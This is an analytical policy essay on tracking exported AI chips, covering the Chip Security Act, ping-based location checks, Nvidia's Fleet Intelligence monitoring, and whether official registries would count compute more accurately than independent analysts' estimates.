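Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, which leaves almost no room for network delay. This accuracy would be far more than enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but would not reliably separate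 Singapore from Johor Bahru, or one data centre from another in the same city.

Checks are harder near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 150 km from it, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China, or within 1 millisecond on the stricter assumption. Several servers in different directions would help, because the chip has to be within the permitted distance of all of them.

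Ping-based checks depend on the secret key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could load it onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would pass every test while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Extracting keys one chip at a time might cost too much to be worthwhile, but a flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would defeat the system. Huizenga's amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips, so the checks might have to rely on whatever protection the hardware already has.

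A successful ping also does not show who is using the chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting GPUs in Johor. The remote access rule deals with those customers.

### The industry's objections

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, have opposed mandatory tracking. They argue that nobody has tested it at scale, that it could make chips less secure and that it would reduce American companies' sales.

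The worry about scale is reasonable. If 1% of a million chips that had not been smuggled failed to respond on a given day because of repairs, power cuts or network faults, investigators would have 10,000 false alarms to explain. Repeated checks would clear most of them, but a country-wide system would still need staff and rules for the rest. The House amendment allows for this by giving owners a reasonable time to repair a mechanism before any report to BIS.

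The objection is weaker against the 2026 texts than it was against Cotton's bill. Companies already know how to count their inventory, and Commerce could begin with audits and attestations while it tested pings on fewer chips. The amendment also limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

Nvidia's private view may also have differed from the industry's public one. The company told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to a November 2026 Newsroom America summary of reporting in MIT Technology Review. This is Foster's account of a private conversation, and a technically feasible system could still raise too many false alarms or be too easy to fool.

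Critics object that software which answers outside requests gives attackers a new target. They also fear that a tool for locating chips could become a tool for switching them off. A ping does not require the ability to disable a chip. The chip only has to sign a number, and its reply reveals nothing about the work it is doing. But Cotton's bill gave some grounds for the fear by directing Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them.

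The House amendment drops that study. It adds a clause under which nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or anything that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. The clause prevents Commerce from reading the act as an order to require them, but leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged. It is therefore narrower than a ban on kill switches, which is how it is often described, and might do little to reassure buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia who distrust Washington.

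Distrust of that kind makes lost sales plausible. If customers thought that American chips sent data to the US government, some might buy from Huawei instead, and the system would not cover those chips at all. Under the amendment, Commerce would have to assess foreign competitors every year. The amendment also allows a waiver if the requirements would unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if existing export powers had not dealt with the competition from foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver and a quantitative justification.

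Tracking could also increase sales. Under both texts, Commerce would recommend where it could relax export rules for chips that have security mechanisms. A country that now struggles to get licences might accept monitoring in return for more chips. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and that probably depends on how quickly Huawei and others can offer a real alternative.

### Nvidia's own tracking system

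On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a broader programme to oversee how customers buy, install and use its products. The company will require neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia said this was meant to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". It is also creating a team for national security and global intelligence.

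The requirement extends an earlier policy under which cloud companies in South-East Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It uses server operating data and message travel times to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is close to what the Chip Security Act would accept as a ping-based check, and it makes it much harder to claim that location tracking is untested.

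Still, 100,000 GPUs is only about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Outsiders also can't judge the system's accuracy from its size. They would need to know how often it reports the wrong location for a chip that hasn't been moved, and how often it misses one that has. Nvidia could find out by shipping a few test chips to undisclosed places and checking whether the system detected the moves.

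The new requirement is well targeted, because regular checks might have exposed the missing GPUs at a cloud company like Megaspeed much earlier. The checks would be less effective against a false buyer that took delivery of servers and never connected them to Nvidia's software. The lack of signals would be a clue only if Nvidia knew to expect them from those chips.

Fleet Intelligence is also a private system. Nvidia runs it, chooses which customers must use it and can change those rules, although Faisal writes that it can track processors for US government audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. The Chip Security Act would legally require every American chip designer that exports advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's competitors, to carry out some form of checking.

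### Supporters who find the bill too weak

Some supporters of chip tracking think negotiators have conceded too much. Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal experience, points out that the audits in the March 2026 text need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move evidence off-site first, so Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. An owner with warning could also borrow chips for the day to hide a shortfall.

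The criticism would be weaker if Commerce combined audits with pings, because chips that responded every day would be hard to borrow. But Commerce could accept periodic audits alone. It could easily fix this in the regulations, since nothing in the House amendment prevents it from requiring surprise visits.

Rehman also objects to the longer deadlines and suspects that they resulted from lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. But with sales growing so quickly, taking the full year would allow many chips to be exported without checks.

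Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports all three chip bills, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as Faisal quotes her. Pings are accurate enough to identify the country in most places. Under the 2026 texts, Commerce could instead accept a company's periodic statement, and it would not have to record the country.

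## Would official figures be better than analysts' estimates?

Governments can demand numbers that analysts have to estimate. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls already lets the Commerce Department require "books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to those controls, and courts can enforce its subpoenas. This could make figures much more accurate, because sales records give the quantity directly, while uncertainty about price alone changes Epoch AI's count of Google's chips by a factor of 1.5.

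Analysts have other advantages. They can estimate the output of companies such as Huawei, whose records no US agency can demand. They can also publish their methods. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives error ranges with its estimates, and Epoch AI publishes the code, so outsiders can find mistakes. An official number without a published method is harder to judge. The Commerce Department's figure for Huawei's 2025 output was a quarter of Epoch AI's, and outsiders still can't tell whether both figures cover the same chips.

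Supporters and critics of the proposals argue mainly about whether governments should collect the data, and much less about whether the results would be more accurate than private estimates. The comparison below is therefore mostly inferred from the relevant laws, BIS's resources and the record of past figures.

### Coverage

The Chip Security Act would allow a record of exported chips only. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States, including much of what the leading AI companies use. Even a perfect record of American chips abroad would therefore cover at most 28% of the total, and less than that because China makes some of its own chips.

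Ownership figures can't show how much the record would miss. Five American companies own 71% of the world's compute, but the record would include their chips in Frankfurt or Johor and omit a foreign company's chips in Texas. The 72% figure measures the right thing, but it is itself a private estimate, and Epoch AI's directory of individual data centres covers only a minority of the world's compute. Without a domestic count, the public would still need analysts to estimate how much the official record left out.

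The record could still be valuable because it would cover the chips that analysts know least about. Epoch AI can't assign about a quarter of Nvidia's compute to named owners, and the groups of owners within that quarter overlap. "Sovereign AI" projects, which foreign governments support, made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but some are also neoclouds. A record that named the user of each exported chip would help separate the groups.

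### How an incomplete count could help

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 AI chips. Its registry lists 850,000 of them, and analysts put the total between 800,000 and 1,250,000. Anyone who treated the registry as complete would undercount the chips by 15%. The analysts' range includes the true total, but it is wide.

The two are more useful together. If every entry in the registry is a real chip that is still in the country, the total can't be below 850,000, so analysts can raise the bottom of their range to that number. This narrows the range by about a ninth but also moves the midpoint from 1,025,000 to 1,050,000, which is further from the truth. The registry rules out some low totals but doesn't show how many chips it has missed.

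Inspectors could use a random sample to estimate what share of a country's chips are in its registry. If they found 340 of 400 sampled chips in the registry, the share would be about 85%. If the registry listed 850,000 chips, the country would then have about 1,000,000 in total (850,000 divided by 0.85). A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the total would probably be between 960,000 and 1,040,000.

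| Method | Estimate | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
| Registry alone | 850,000 | None given |
| Analysts alone | 800,000–1,250,000 | 450,000 |
| Analysts, with the registry as a minimum | 850,000–1,250,000 | 400,000 |
| Registry, corrected by a random sample | 960,000–1,040,000 | 80,000 |

But inspectors can only sample from places they know about. Suppose 100,000 of the unregistered chips are in data centres that nobody has found. The inspectors would then sample from 900,000 chips, 94% of them in the registry, and would estimate the total at about 900,000. Both of the analysts' ranges in the table would still contain the true total, but the inspectors' much narrower range would not.

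False or outdated entries inflate the count. If 100,000 of the registered chips were duplicates or had been scrapped, the registry would prove only that the country had at least 750,000. The low end of the analysts' range was already higher than that.

Even ambitious official schemes would benefit from outside evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would give governments far more power than any US bill. It would still have them combine mandatory reports with supply-chain tracking, open-source intelligence, electricity data and whistleblowers to find existing chips.

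### False reports and honest mistakes

Official records depend on companies knowing the truth and reporting it. Nvidia's public statements about smuggling show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company doesn't know the truth or isn't reporting it.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Fortune reported. He argued that Nvidia's latest systems were too large to smuggle easily, since one weighed nearly two tons, and that customers monitored themselves. In *To Track or Not to Track*, *The Wire China* contrasted his remark with the newly proposed Chip Security Act, which it described as a demand for proof.

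On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, was diverting chips, so he knew of the investigation when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

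Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. "It was not a lie," he replied, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), adding that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He said Nvidia had stopped the sales because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let it look at some of the equipment during inspections. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

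Even if Huang's account is accurate, it shows the limits of a registry based on sellers' reports. Nvidia knew what it had sold to Megaspeed but not where all the chips were. Huang told the senators that the company was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the media. If BIS had asked Nvidia in May 2025 how many of its chips had been smuggled, an answer of zero would have matched what Huang was telling reporters, whereas CNAS's central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000.

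Analysts did better on that question, but partly because of official investigations. Analysts can't search a warehouse or question an executive under oath, and much of the evidence behind Epoch AI's later smuggling estimate came from indictments.

The threat of penalties should also make official reports more reliable than voluntary statements. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, according to the agency head's prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). Large listed companies have good reason to avoid such penalties. Smugglers are already breaking the law, so a reporting duty would probably change their behaviour much less. Official data might therefore be most accurate for the companies that analysts already understand best.

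No one knows how well compute reporting would withstand deliberate evasion. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Ansari says President Biden's 2023 order showed that compute reporting is practical, but calls its accuracy and completeness "untested under adversarial conditions". The claim about practicality is somewhat generous, because Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department had finalized its reporting rules.

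The available checks work best when companies cooperate. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Secure meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

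Inspectors could start much sooner. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe visits in which inspectors would count a data centre's chips and install cameras to check that none left. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips through the supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspections and supply-chain tracking both require access that governments can demand but analysts usually can't.

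### What to count

Two accurate counts can still differ because they measure different things. For example, China's share of the world total is larger when measured in chips than in processing power.

Computing power can also be measured by electricity use, but the result depends on which equipment is counted. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated maximum power of its AI chips, according to Epoch AI, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. An H100 has a rated maximum of 700 watts, so one gigawatt of H100s could mean 1.4 million chips if the figure covers only the chips, or about 700,000 if it covers the whole site.

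An official count could avoid most of this confusion by recording the number of chips of each model. Anyone could then convert those numbers into operations or watts. Converting in the other direction is much harder, because a total in gigawatts doesn't show which chips are using the power.

Ownership is harder to define. Technology companies sometimes share ownership of a data centre with its developer or outside investors through a separate company. Epoch AI expects this arrangement at Meta's planned Hyperion site, and informally attributes the compute at such sites to the technology company. A registry of legal owners might instead list an unfamiliar holding company, making its total for Meta precise but too low for anyone interested in Meta's ability to train models.

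The same problem affects users. The House amendment's record would include each chip's "current end-user", but export law usually applies that term to whoever receives and operates the goods, which could be the neocloud rather than the AI company renting from it. Epoch AI's ownership figures also credit rented chips to the cloud company, so the official record might add little on this question. Identifying who rents the chips matters for enforcement. In his opening statement, the Senate Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

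Thresholds can exclude chips for technical reasons. Ansari notes that under the 2023 order, a cluster was reportable only if its network links were faster than 100 gigabits a second and it exceeded a set level of processing power. A company with the same chips but slower links would not have had to report them.

The total also depends on when a chip is counted. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its seller books the revenue, which can happen when a server maker receives it, weeks or months before it starts running. A registry that tracked chips from the factory would count it earlier, and a survey of working data centres would count it later.

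### Secrecy and delay

The public might never see the official record. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the amendment applies section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to the data. Under that section, Commerce must withhold information it obtains through licence applications, reporting requirements or investigations, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The U.S. Code also exempts this information from freedom-of-information requests.

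Congress has more access. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can request the information, and so can the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. But a committee can't release information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, could probably obtain the record but couldn't publish it on her own.

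Section 1761(h) doesn't say whether Commerce could publish totals based on confidential records, but it probably could. The next part of the law says reporting requirements should allow for the "compilation of useful trade statistics", and BIS already publishes the number of licence applications it processes each year. The Census Bureau also compiles statistics from individual export filings, which are confidential under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*.

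A table of AI chips by country could work the same way, although it would have gaps. If one company owned nearly all the advanced chips in a small country, the national total would reveal that company's holdings. Statistical agencies usually withhold such figures or combine them with others. Commerce could also share licensing information with other federal agencies case by case, which might allow government economists to study records that the public couldn't see.

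Official figures can also be slow to appear. In spring 2026, BIS's most recent annual report still covered fiscal 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. BIS had published its 2025 report by late July, but in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren was still asking for the 2024 report, which the law requires.

Such delays would make even a perfect count misleading. More than half of the compute that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year, so an exact count from the end of 2024 would have been more than 50% too low a year later. Epoch AI's intervals often span a factor of two, so a year's delay could introduce about as much error as all the guesswork in a private estimate. Analysts could fill the gap by starting from the last official count and estimating only the sales since then.

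### Whether BIS could do the work

BIS would have to maintain and check the record with staff who already have too much to do. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". According to his FY27 testimony, the enforcement unit has 299 positions in fiscal 2026, and 25 enforcement officials are overseas.

According to GAO, the agency's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but it had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. It has since lost 101 employees, or 19%, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported by Tom's Hardware. The average time to process a licence application rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, while the number processed fell from nearly 38,000 to 30,500.

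BIS may get more money. The Trump administration requested $450 million for it in fiscal 2027, compared with $235 million in 2026, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to approve the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for BIS, which is more than four-fifths of the requested increase, but the bill was still a committee draft in mid-November.

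The request is mainly for enforcement. It would raise the unit to 669 positions and put 65 officials overseas. The new domestic posts would include 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. These staff could use a chip registry to find smugglers, but publishing timely statistics would require different work.

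BIS's 25 overseas officials could make roughly 1,250 visits a year if each audited one data centre a week for 50 weeks. But they also handle every other kind of controlled export. If chips took up a tenth of their time, they could make 125 visits, or 325 with 65 officials. That might be enough for the largest foreign sites, but probably not for frequent surprise visits to every neocloud.

Collecting basic sales figures would require far fewer people. A handful of companies design most of the world's AI chips, so BIS or a statistical agency could ask each of them once a quarter how many chips of each model it had shipped to each country. These counts would replace the price assumptions that cause much of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's totals, and the survey could include chips sold in the United States. But Commerce's existing power to demand records is for enforcing export controls, so a survey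 that covered domestic sales might need a new law.
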